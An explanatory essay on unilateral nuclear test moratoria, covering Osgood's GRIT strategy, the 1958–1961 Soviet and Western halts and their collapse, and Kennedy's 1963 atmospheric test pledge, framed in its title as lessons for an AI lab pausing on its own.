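# Unilateral nuclear test halts and whether rivals follow: lessons for a single AI lab's pause

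## The idea that one side can stop first

A unilateral nuclear test halt is a nuclear-armed state's decision to stop test explosions before its rivals agree to do the same. Such a halt is a moratorium, a declared stop that no treaty requires and that the government can end at will. The Soviet Union announced one in 1958 and another in 1985. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and several nuclear powers stopped altogether in the early 1990s. Some rivals followed and others carried on testing. In 2026 AI companies announced pauses of their own, which also raised the question of how competitors respond when one of them stops first.

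The best-known theory of how stopping first could work comes from *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, a 1962 book by Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Under GRIT, one side takes a series of unilateral initiatives, which are steps of restraint made without first getting the other side to agree to do the same.

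### Why rivals keep going when both would gain from stopping

Suppose two states are both testing weapons. Each values mutual restraint at 4, testing while the other has stopped at 3, testing while the other tests at 2, and being the only one to stop at 0. Theorists call this an assurance game. Each side most prefers mutual restraint but will stop only if it trusts the other to stop. If a government puts the chance that its rival will stop at p, stopping is worth 4p and testing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better only when p is above two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at one-half will both go on testing, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

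Osgood thought negotiation could not supply the missing trust in the Cold War, because each side waited for the other to concede first and took every move as a threat. In an October 1961 talk to a campus disarmament group, he described a "psychological mirror image" in which each belligerent step drew a belligerent answer and each camp confirmed the other's picture of it as a bogeyman, according to the Harvard Crimson's report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*.

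Part of the suspicion can be explained without psychology. A missile that one government builds to deter an attack looks to its rival much like a missile for launching one. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* is one of several works that describe the Cold War as a security dilemma, in which measures that each superpower thought defensive persuaded the other that it faced an aggressor.

On that reading, a tragedy in the words of the 1998 article, neither government had to be wicked for the arms race to run.

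Osgood thought that habits of mind made matters worse. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) reports that people produce sentences whose parts agree in tone ("Tom is tall and strong") faster than sentences whose parts clash ("Tom is tall but weak"). He took this as one sign that people generally prefer consistent pictures, a preference he called psycho-logic. By this logic, if we are good and fair, the opponent must be bad and unfair. The opponent's new missile fits that picture, but a concession clashes with it, and the easiest way to resolve the clash is to decide that the concession is a trick. He recalled that in the 1960s many Americans could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had fallen out and suspected a Communist ruse.

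The speed at which people form sentences is thin evidence about how governments decide. But it matters whether the suspicion is mostly error, because reassurance can correct an error but not remove a real conflict of interest. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz argued that the Cold War was a matter of national interests, and that advocates of unilateral steps were expecting calm, rational answers from officials whom years of stress had made irrational. He also suspected that agreements between the two superpowers would have to come first, to create the climate for unilateral steps. But he opened his essay with a good reply to his own doubts. The disarmament advocate Mulford Sibley had pointed out that nobody negotiated the arms race, which grew out of unilateral steps as each side responded to the other's.

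A simple model shows what that habit of answering could do in the other direction. The sociologists Bartos and Wehr, in *Escalation and Deescalation*, borrow a pair of equations that Lewis Fry Richardson devised to study arms races. For one side the equation is

dP/dt = rO − uP + h

where P and O are how coercively the two sides are behaving, r is the strength of the tendency to answer in kind, u is the tendency to ease off unprompted, and h is hostility. The equation for the other side is the same with P and O exchanged. If u is larger than r, both sides settle at a level of h/(u − r). With r at 0.3, u at 0.8 and h at 5, that level is 10. Now let one side alone become readier to ease off, with its u at 1.2. The equations then settle at about 6.3 for that side and about 8.6 for its rival, even though the rival's own dispositions are exactly what they were.

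The rival de-escalates because the model assumes that it reciprocates (r is positive). The model therefore describes how restraint spreads among rivals who reciprocate, but it cannot be used to predict whether real governments will. It also implies that coercion falls to zero only if hostility does, which fits Osgood's approach. A strategy that removes weapons but leaves hostility in place will therefore stop short of peace.

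### Osgood's rules

Osgood modelled GRIT on escalation. In a deliberate build-up, each side acts without asking permission, each step pushes the opponent to respond, and the steps are limited in size. Osgood kept these three features but used the steps to lower tension. He called this "an arms race in reverse" in his 1962 book, according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine that quoted six of his rules. By 1983 he had ten rules, with a reason for each.

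The initiator publicly announces a step some time before taking it and presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Sudden moves alarm people, and explaining the policy gives the initiator some influence over how the opponent interprets the move. In 1962 Osgood also wanted the opponent to be unable to predict, before the announcement, what the step would be or when it would come, but that rule is not in the 1983 list.

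In the announcement, the initiator invites its opponent to reciprocate but leaves the form open. If it spells out exactly what it wants, the invitation starts to sound like a demand, which carries an implied threat. Osgood also had a psychological reason for leaving the form open. He believed that reciprocating voluntarily softens an opponent more than anything else, including what the initiator does.

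Then the initiator carries out the step on the date it gave, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. It keeps going for a considerable period even if no answer comes. Osgood compared this to "the steady pounding on a nail" and admitted that it was the rule most military men disliked. Neither version of the rules sets the length of this period. That is a problem because a government that has stopped testing and had no answer for a year will want to know whether waiting longer could still work or is only letting its rival get ahead.

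If the opponent responds with a step of comparable weight, the initiator can take a larger one next. Otherwise, the next step stays about as risky as the last, so the initiator's exposure remains roughly constant unless the opponent has earned more trust.

Two of the rules protect deterrence. No step may reduce the initiator's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation, and no step may cripple its ability to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. Osgood thought a secure nuclear force allowed a state to take small risks. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, noted in 2021 that his later lists of rules gave much more emphasis to protecting the initiator from a rival that defects.

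Osgood also wanted the steps to span different spheres (military, economic, scientific) and different parts of the world, so that the initiator does not weaken itself in one place or keep pressing the opponent on the same spot. By this rule, a test moratorium of any length can be only one step in a GRIT campaign. He complained that most real examples were "one-shot affairs", with the sole exception of the Kennedy initiatives of 1963.

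The remaining rules concern whether the rival believes the initiator. The initiator must not mix conciliatory steps with threats, because each destroys the credibility of the other. Its steps should also be as unambiguous as possible and open to verification, so that the rival can check that it is keeping to its restraint. Matthew Bunn wrote in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a good step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These demands conflict, because an insincere government could also take a step that gives up almost nothing. This is why later theorists focused so much on costly signals.

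### What happens when the rival takes advantage

GRIT includes firm resistance as well as concessions, though it is often mistaken for turning the other cheek. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991), a survey of ways to break deadlocks, summarised Osgood's position as a carrot and a stick. If the opponent tries to change the status quo by force, the initiator resists firmly, aiming to restore it. If the opponent reduces tension, the initiator responds with a further reduction as a reward. Psychologists built this combination into laboratory tests of GRIT. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), a simulated player followed a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation.

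An opponent can also exploit a step by taking the benefit and doing nothing in return. Keeping each step small limits the loss, but this protection weakens as the process succeeds and the steps grow. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a side which behaved well when the stakes were small will do so when they are large and it has more to gain by cheating. An opponent could even reciprocate the early steps with the intention of cheating on a later one.

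In an invented case, state A announces in March that it will conduct no nuclear tests for a year from 1 April. It calls this the first of several steps to reduce tension and invites state B to take a step of its own choosing. B's newspapers call it propaganda. A stops on 1 April anyway, and B tests a weapon two weeks later. In June A takes a second step of about the same size in another field by lifting a ban on selling farm machinery to B. In July B's navy blocks a strait that ships of both countries use. A sends escorts, reopens the strait, goes no further, and leaves both earlier steps in place. In September B postpones a series of tests planned for the autumn. A then takes a larger step and stops producing plutonium for weapons.

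### Tit-for-tat, the conditional offer and gradualism

If A had been playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, it would have tested again as soon as B did. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs met in pairs for 200 rounds. According to Wagner, a program earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 if it defected alone and 0 if it cooperated alone. This scoring makes each round a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

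Tit-for-tat does well from a fresh start, but the Cold War rivals did not have one. If two tit-for-tat players have both just defected, they keep copying each other's defection and get 1 point each per round indefinitely. If they have been cooperating and one defects even once, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Bartos and Wehr compare this to a Sicilian vendetta, which ends only when somebody makes the first move toward reconciliation. The version of tit-for-tat they describe therefore includes an occasional unilateral easing.

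Wagner sees GRIT as resting on the same premise as tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving rule than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, and it would have beaten tit-for-tat in the tournament had anyone entered it. The two approaches match for the first month or two of A's campaign. After B's second refusal, however, tit-for-two-tats would have had A test again, whereas Osgood wanted A to continue with steps of the same size. GRIT also relies on announcements, explanations and moves of different sizes, none of which the tournament allowed. Tit-for-tat's advantage is that no rival can exploit it for long.

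A conditional offer ("I will if you will") carries even less risk, because nothing happens until the other side accepts. This is also a weakness, because the two sides must agree on terms and inspection before either has done anything to earn trust, and a government that already expects tricks will look for one in the offer. Horowitz counted an initiative as genuinely unilateral only if it made no demand. Real test halts often fall between the two forms, because a government may stop at once but say it will resume if its rival tests.

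One argument against stopping first is that it could delay a settlement. The negotiation theorist William Zartman argued that parties negotiate when a stalemate hurts them, and Wagner points out that, on this view, de-escalation could cause such a delay by making the stalemate easier to bear. Osgood expected the opposite, that small steps would prepare the ground for formal talks. A test halt could plausibly have either effect, depending on whether public pressure for a treaty survives it.

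In the same years, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni developed a strategy similar to GRIT, called gradualism. It also opens with limited gestures that require nothing in return and are meant to build communication and trust. Osgood's rules mainly cover how to take each step, but Etzioni was equally concerned with where the steps should lead. He saw a freeze on new weapons as a stage on the way to abolition, and he expected ideological hostility to fade during the process as the two sides found more in common. He thought the approach could gain a great deal and lose little, because the opening gestures gave up so little of military value.

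### What nuclear tests were for

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since the first, in New Mexico in July 1945. Most were meant to find out whether a design worked. In a hydrogen bomb, one nuclear explosion sets off a second, and early computers could not reliably predict the result. Designers who wanted warheads light enough for a missile also had to test them. Other tests measured what an explosion does to ships, buildings and electronics, or checked that a fire or a fall would not set off a weapon. States also used tests to display their power.

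A state that stops testing keeps every weapon it has. It mostly gives up improvements, along with some confidence in new or altered designs. This fits Osgood's rule about deterrence unusually well, and a government can reverse the decision, although reopening a test site takes time. When one side is ahead, it sacrifices less by stopping, and the other side may suspect that the halt is meant to preserve that lead.

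About a quarter of all tests took place in the atmosphere. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, makes it radioactive, and drops it downwind. A very large one lifts debris into the stratosphere, where it circles the globe and comes down over months or years. Iodine-131 from this fallout reaches people through milk and collects in the thyroid. Strontium-90 lodges in bone because the body treats it like calcium. In March 1954 an American test of about 15 megatons at Bikini Atoll contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fallout became a political issue around the world.

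Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from outside the tester's borders. American aircraft carrying filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and large explosions in the air also send out pressure waves that instruments record at great distances. Rivals can therefore check whether a government is keeping a promise not to test in the atmosphere.

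An underground test keeps nearly all of its radioactivity in the rock if the shaft is deep enough and the seal holds, though some tests have leaked. Rivals must then rely on seismic waves to detect it. In the late 1950s and 1960s, small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and scientists worked out that a tester could muffle the signal further by firing the device inside a large cavity. Checking a complete halt therefore seemed to require inspectors on the other side's territory, which was far more contentious than flying filters over the ocean to detect atmospheric tests. A halt to atmospheric tests alone satisfied Osgood's rule on verification almost automatically and answered the public's main complaint. It also required less of the side that stopped, because its weapons designers could keep testing underground.

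### When a rival's restraint counts as an answer

In the invented case, B postponed its autumn tests in September. Suppose B's engineers had found a fault in the new warhead and needed the winter to repair it. B would then have postponed the tests whatever A did, but its government would have been glad to present the delay as a response to A. Outside observers could not have distinguished this delay from a real response.

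A rival's restraint counts as reciprocation only if the rival would not have shown it without the first side's step. Writers on the subject have often applied a looser standard. Osgood described 1963 as a sequence of moves and treated the later ones as answers to the earlier ones. Horowitz credited the Washington–Moscow hot line and the 1963 test ban partly to unilateral pressure, but warned a few pages later that it was "too facile" to claim every easing of tension as a victory for unilateral action.

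Dates alone cannot show whether a rival stopped because the other side did. A state that has just finished a long series of tests has little to lose by pausing, and public alarm about fallout may push both governments to stop at the same time. Better evidence comes from what the rival had planned before the halt, what its leaders said to one another in private, and whether it gave up something it was about to do. Osgood asked only for an answer in some form, so a halt in bomber production can answer a halt in tests. The answer can also be partial: a rival that cuts ten scheduled tests to six because the other side has stopped has reciprocated, even though it is still testing.

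## The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and its collapse

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's legislature, decreed an end to all Soviet tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons and called on the United States and Britain to stop as well. The decree left the Soviet government free to resume testing if the other two continued. Nikita Khrushchev, who had just become head of that government, repeated the offer in a letter to President Dwight Eisenhower on 4 April.

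The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one it had announced long before. Eisenhower complained about the timing in his reply of 8 April, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958). He wrote that Moscow was promising "in bold headlines" not to test and adding "in small type" that it might. He refused to stop testing, arguing that the real problem was the weapons themselves, but proposed that technicians from both sides start work at once on how to check a halt.

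The American series went ahead, with more than thirty explosions in the Pacific between 28 April and 26 July by Khrushchev's count. Britain tested too. Khrushchev gave that count in answers to the newspaper Pravda, and the Soviet diplomat Arkadev (1958) forwarded the answers to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

Meanwhile, Khrushchev had agreed to the technical talks, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. They designed a network of 170 control posts. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with a narrative history, reports that the experts estimated the network would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

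The experts finished on 21 August, and Eisenhower made his offer the next day in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October. The United States would stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It would then renew the halt a year at a time, provided an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

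Khrushchev accepted the date but objected to the terms. He told Pravda that a one-year halt meant nothing because it took a year to prepare the next series of tests. Much the same objection applied to his own halt in March, which came straight after a Soviet series. He also announced that the Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its pledge. All three governments then hurried through more tests in September and October. Time reported in *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* that Soviet officials spoke of continuing until they had roughly matched the Western total for the year.

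The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, but the Soviet Union tested again in the first days of November. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said these shots freed the United States from its offer, but it would hold off "for the time being" and reconsider if Moscow did not soon stop. The Soviet tests ended, and none of the three governments tested again for almost three years. A strict tit-for-tat player would have answered the November shots with a test. Eisenhower's decision not to looks more like Osgood's advice than anything either side had done in the spring.

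### Whether the Soviet step caused the Western halt

The Soviet announcement hurt Washington. *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the State Department issued a rebuttal within an hour and that some Democrats in Congress accused the administration of handing Moscow a propaganda victory. On 28 April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked a group of advisers whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

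Eisenhower had worried about how others saw the United States well before Khrushchev acted. In May 1954, two months after the Bikini test, he told his National Security Council that people seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium could put the Soviets on the spot. Protest against fallout had grown since then. But he lacked an argument against the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons and wanted to keep testing.

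On 27 March 1958, four days before the Soviet decree, a panel of Eisenhower's scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that verifying a test ban was technically possible. The panel also expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of that year, so a halt would preserve an American lead. The Geneva experts, including the Soviet ones, then endorsed the finding on verification. When a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission protested to Eisenhower on 20 August, Eisenhower answered that the commission's position offered no prospect except an endless arms race.

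The expert talks were linked to the Soviet halt, because Eisenhower proposed them in his reply to Khrushchev. But the Australian prime minister Robert Menzies (1961) recalled in *Nuclear Test* that Western governments had already suggested a meeting of experts on inspection in July 1957, and that the Soviet Union had not responded. The Soviet Union agreed in 1958, and that concession probably did as much as its decree halting tests to bring about the Western halt.

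The Soviet halt probably brought the Western decision forward, but it does not seem to have been enough to cause it, and the West at most partly reciprocated. The United States and Britain kept testing for five months after Khrushchev had asked them to stop. They stopped only after the experts had reported, and they set their own terms and a start date that left time for another round of tests. By then the Soviet Union was testing again, so its unilateral halt had lasted only about six months.

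### A moratorium made of separate statements

No treaty bound the three governments. Each had announced its own halt, on slightly different terms. Eisenhower had promised to stop testing for a year. In August 1959 the Soviet government declared that it would not resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests*, a New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

The United States had by then extended its own halt to the end of 1959, and in December senior officials met to decide what to do next. The Defense Department wanted to test. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, suggested privately treating the moratorium as week to week while publicly saying that the government had no present intention of testing, according to a *Memorandum of Meeting* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Vice President Richard Nixon concluded that Eisenhower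 could hardly announce new tests just before a summit and a planned visit to Russia.

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, announced that the moratorium would lapse on 31 December. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance. It still did not test, but from January 1960 its only commitment was to give warning first, while the Soviet Union still had a public promise not to be the first to resume testing.

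France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The declarations of 1958 had made no provision for a fourth nuclear power. The Soviet pledge was conditional on the Western powers not resuming their tests, and France had no earlier tests to resume. But France was a member of NATO, so a Soviet official could reasonably say that the opposing alliance was still testing. Czechoslovakia made this argument in a declaration circulated at the United Nations in 1961, complaining that the United States and Britain had sat in Geneva and done nothing to make their ally stop.

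### Earthquakes and inspectors

Negotiators in Geneva were supposed to replace these statements with a treaty but failed, mainly over underground tests. The experts had left open who would staff the control posts and who could order an inspection when instruments picked up a suspicious tremor. The Soviets wanted the host country to supply most of the staff and wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections.

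In January 1959, about two months into the talks, the Americans announced that the experts had been too optimistic. Air Force analysts had studied underground tests from 1958 and concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that small earthquakes were more common. Dulles privately admitted that Moscow would see this as "a breach of faith". The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions.

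The Soviet side was right to doubt the numbers. Burr and Montford report that the analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that the secrecy of the analysts' work kept the error hidden for several years.

Muffling a test in an underground cavity could have made it even harder to detect. In theory, the method could cut the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like half a kiloton. According to the theory, developed by Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, even a ten-kiloton bomb would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, the size of a cube 100 metres on each side. Many officials thought nobody would dig one, but after a briefing on the method in July 1959, Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

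Khrushchev made a concession in May 1959 when he suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, which would make a veto unnecessary. The two sides then argued about the number. By the summer of 1960 the Americans and British wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three.

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If a government hid five tests among those 100 and inspectors picked sites at random, 20 inspections would have about a two in three chance of reaching at least one test. Three inspections would have about a one in seven chance. The higher chance might deter a cautious government, while the lower one might not. This calculation assumes that inspectors who reached the right place would find something, but Harold Brown, a scientific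 adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that the chance of a successful inspection was very small.

Both governments also cared about what inspectors might see besides evidence of nuclear tests. Eisenhower liked the idea of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A government that wants to hide its weakness has a reason to refuse inspection even if it means to keep its word, so refusal was weaker evidence of cheating than the Americans tended to assume.

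The two sides were closest to agreement in the spring of 1960. The Soviet side accepted an American plan to ban all tests except small underground ones, on condition that a moratorium cover the small tests while scientists worked on detecting them. Eisenhower agreed to a one-year moratorium and left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

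### The Soviet resumption

On 21 June 1961 Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did. The United States had not resumed testing by 10 July, when he called his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that Soviet tests would restart that autumn (Alex Wellerstein, *An unearthly spectacle*, 2021). The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev snapped that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

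The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. That autumn it carried out 24 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site, with a combined yield of 86.2 megatons, according to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), which draws mainly on Russian sources. The same number of tests there in 1958 had yielded 16.2 megatons. With tests at other sites, the 1961 series came to about 50.

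More than half of the Novaya Zemlya total came from the largest bomb ever exploded, on 30 October. The designers had built a bomb capable of 100 megatons and then halved its power by replacing uranium with lead, which also cut the fallout. The official yield is 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues prefer an earlier Russian figure of 58.

On 3 September President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests only, without inspectors. Two days later, after a third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times." Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September.

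The first American test, on 15 September, yielded a disappointing 2.6 kilotons because larger devices were not ready. The United States could not begin atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. That Pacific series included more than 30 explosions and totalled about 40 megatons, less than the single Soviet bomb of October 1961.

### Had Moscow prepared in secret?

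American and allied officials said that the Soviet Union had used the talks as cover for preparing new tests. Spain's delegate told a United Nations committee that autumn that the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium with explosions "prepared in secret". The charge is largely correct. Khrushchev had decided by 10 July to resume testing, but his diplomats stayed in Geneva for the next seven weeks, and the American negotiator was still bringing new proposals there in late August. Khalturin and colleagues report that, during the moratorium, Soviet workers built a large new area at Novaya Zemlya for tests at the 100-megaton level.

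The building work does not show that Moscow had planned from the start to break the halt, since a government can prepare a site in case it needs one. American intelligence agencies took roughly this view on 7 September in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), published by the Office of the Historian. They described many months of contingent preparation and dated the decision itself to late July, slightly later than the Kremlin meeting. The big bomb was also a late idea. Its designers had about four months, although they could reuse a casing left over from a 1956 project. The agencies treated secret tests during the moratorium only as a possibility.

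The United States had been preparing too. Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. In July 1961 Kennedy ordered preparations for tests no earlier than 1962, and in early August he told his National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", adding that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. Moscow exaggerated when it claimed that the Americans were about to test, but they were moving towards it. Khrushchev's conduct differed in that he had a fixed date in mind while he was still publicly promising not to test first.

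### The Soviet reasons

Khrushchev publicly justified the tests by pointing to Berlin. He said that the Western powers were threatening war over his plan for a German peace treaty and that his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart", according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, from the news digest Realtime 1960s. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 also gave Berlin a major role, but it described the test series as a stronger display of strength, meant to win concessions that other displays had failed to produce.

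Khrushchev had wanted to resume testing for some time because of the military balance, and the Berlin crisis explains why he acted in the summer of 1961. On 8 September, a Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons to the Soviet Union's 70. The real American figure was closer to 200. The Soviet Union also had hardly any long-range missiles in service, and its designers wanted lighter warheads, warheads that needed less of the scarce nuclear material, and weapons to shoot down missiles.

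American advisers agreed that the halt favoured their side. Bethe had said so in 1958, and a panel that reported to Kennedy in the summer of 1961 found that without tests the United States would keep a degree of technological superiority for some time. Dulles had suggested in 1958 that the expert talks cooled Soviet interest by showing Soviet scientists how far behind they were. The American lead made a moratorium acceptable in Washington but hard for Moscow to tolerate, because a halt that freezes an unequal position gives the weaker side a growing reason to leave.

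The French tests look more like a justification for the Soviet return to testing than a cause of it. Khrushchev did not resume testing until eighteen months after the first French test, and the Soviet Union had far more to fear from American weapons than from a handful of French ones.

### What American officials concluded

By early 1962 Kennedy was saying that monitors to detect Soviet tests would no longer be enough and that he would also require inspections for test preparations, Time reported in *The Atom Decision to Test*. By then a panel under Bethe had studied the Soviet test series and found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. Officials concluded from this that an open society that keeps a moratorium in good faith lets its test crews and equipment run down, while a closed one can prepare in secret and gain months by testing first.

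This point has considerable merit, since the American atmospheric tests did begin nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. But the years of argument over earthquakes had been about the American fear of hidden underground tests. Khrushchev announced his tests and held them mostly in the open air, where American acoustic sensors detected the first one almost immediately. Twenty inspections a year of suspicious tremors would not have stopped him. A treaty might have made him hesitate, because he would have had to break an agreement with two other governments as well as his own declaration.

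The offer of 3 September 1961 took a more modest approach, a partial ban that needed no inspectors. In July 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The 1963 treaty was a partial ban of this kind. Ronald Reagan's advisers still remembered the moratorium's collapse in 1961 when another Soviet leader announced a halt more than twenty years later.

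## Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests in 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy returned to the idea of stopping atmospheric tests, this time without waiting for Khrushchev to agree. *American University Commencement* (1963), the text of his speech to graduating students in Washington, mostly asks Americans to rethink their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. Near the end, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to begin high-level talks in Moscow soon, with the aim of a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He also said that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none, and would "not be the first to resume."

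Kennedy said he was making the pledge to show good faith. He said it could not replace a binding treaty, but he hoped it would help bring one about. He set no end date. His condition covered every other state, so one atmospheric test by France, or by China once it had a bomb, would have freed the United States to resume. The pledge did not cover underground tests.

Very few people worked on the speech. Norman Cousins, a writer and peace activist who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, urged the president to give it and supplied a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, drew on. Kennedy and Sorensen did not tell the Pentagon and the State Department about the speech until the last moment in case officials tried to stop them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*.

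### What the pledge cost

The pledge required little military sacrifice. The big American series in the Pacific had ended in November 1962, and the Soviet Union had held its last atmospheric test on 25 December, so neither country had tested in the atmosphere for more than five months when Kennedy spoke. *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) reports that Carl Kaysen, on the National Security Council staff, told Kennedy that the results of the Pacific tests were "of moderate importance" and were unlikely to affect the strategic balance. American designers could also keep testing underground, and did so that summer.

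The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, saw more value in atmospheric tests. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could stay ahead in every area of nuclear weapons technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments" (quoted by Burr and Montford from the declassified record). They had a point, since some things, such as what a high-altitude explosion does to radar, are very hard to learn underground. But the disadvantage of not testing in the atmosphere would build up over years, and Kennedy could end the halt whenever he chose.

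Khrushchev could therefore have complained, as Eisenhower did in 1958, that the other side was stopping just after finishing a series of tests. He did not, perhaps because the Soviet Union had just finished a series too. It was not testing at the time, so matching Kennedy's pledge only required it to hold off on new tests.

The rest of the speech was probably riskier for Kennedy than the halt. He praised Soviet achievements, recalled the 20 million Soviet dead of the Second World War, and told Americans not to see only "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". The Columbus Dispatch called this an "appeasement cue". Kennedy faced an election in seventeen months and had some reason to avoid such language, so his using it was better evidence of his intentions than a halt to tests he had not scheduled.

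Soon after the pledge, in June, Kennedy and Macmillan exchanged messages about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, according to a document list from the Office of the Historian. On 22 June Macmillan gave his views on possible Soviet testing and on how to limit the damage if the news leaked. The two leaders still went ahead with the Moscow talks, and Kennedy did not resume atmospheric tests.

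### The steps that followed

The months after the speech brought a run of conciliatory moves. Some of them would have happened without it.

| Date in 1963 | Step | Did it answer the speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Soviet diplomats stop opposing United Nations observers for Yemen | Possibly, but they had raised the objection only days earlier |
| 12 June | The Soviet government newspaper Izvestia prints the speech | Yes |
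| 15 June | Khrushchev announces an end to the production of strategic bombers | Doubtful, as he had been cutting bombers for years |
| June | Soviet stations stop jamming the Voice of America | Probably |
| 20 June | The two governments sign the hot line agreement | No, it was nearly complete |
| 2 July | Khrushchev offers a ban on all tests except underground ones | In part |
| 15–25 July | American, British and Soviet negotiators agree on a treaty in Moscow | The three leaders had agreed to the talks before the speech |
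| 5 August | The three foreign ministers sign the treaty | Only through those talks |
| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint expedition to the Moon | It was a further American initiative |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union | No, the Soviet harvest had failed |
| 17 October | Both governments back a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Only indirectly, after the treaty |

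The clearest Soviet responses to Kennedy's speech were also the smallest. Izvestia printed the text two days after he spoke, including his criticisms of communism. According to Realtime1960s' *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry*, the paper had a reported circulation of more than 4.5 million, and Muscovites read the speech eagerly. The Soviets also let through nearly all of the Voice of America's Russian broadcast of the speech, and soon afterwards they stopped jamming the station. These steps involved no military concessions, but they let Soviet citizens read and hear an American leader sounding reasonable after their government had spent years describing such leaders as warmongers.

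Khrushchev had wanted to cut bomber production for at least three years before the bomber announcement, though he may have chosen the moment to please Kennedy. He preferred missiles, and in January 1960 he had told the Supreme Soviet that his government had cut bomber production sharply and might end it altogether. Clinton St. Quarterly nonetheless presents the announcement as the first sign of an immediate Soviet response.

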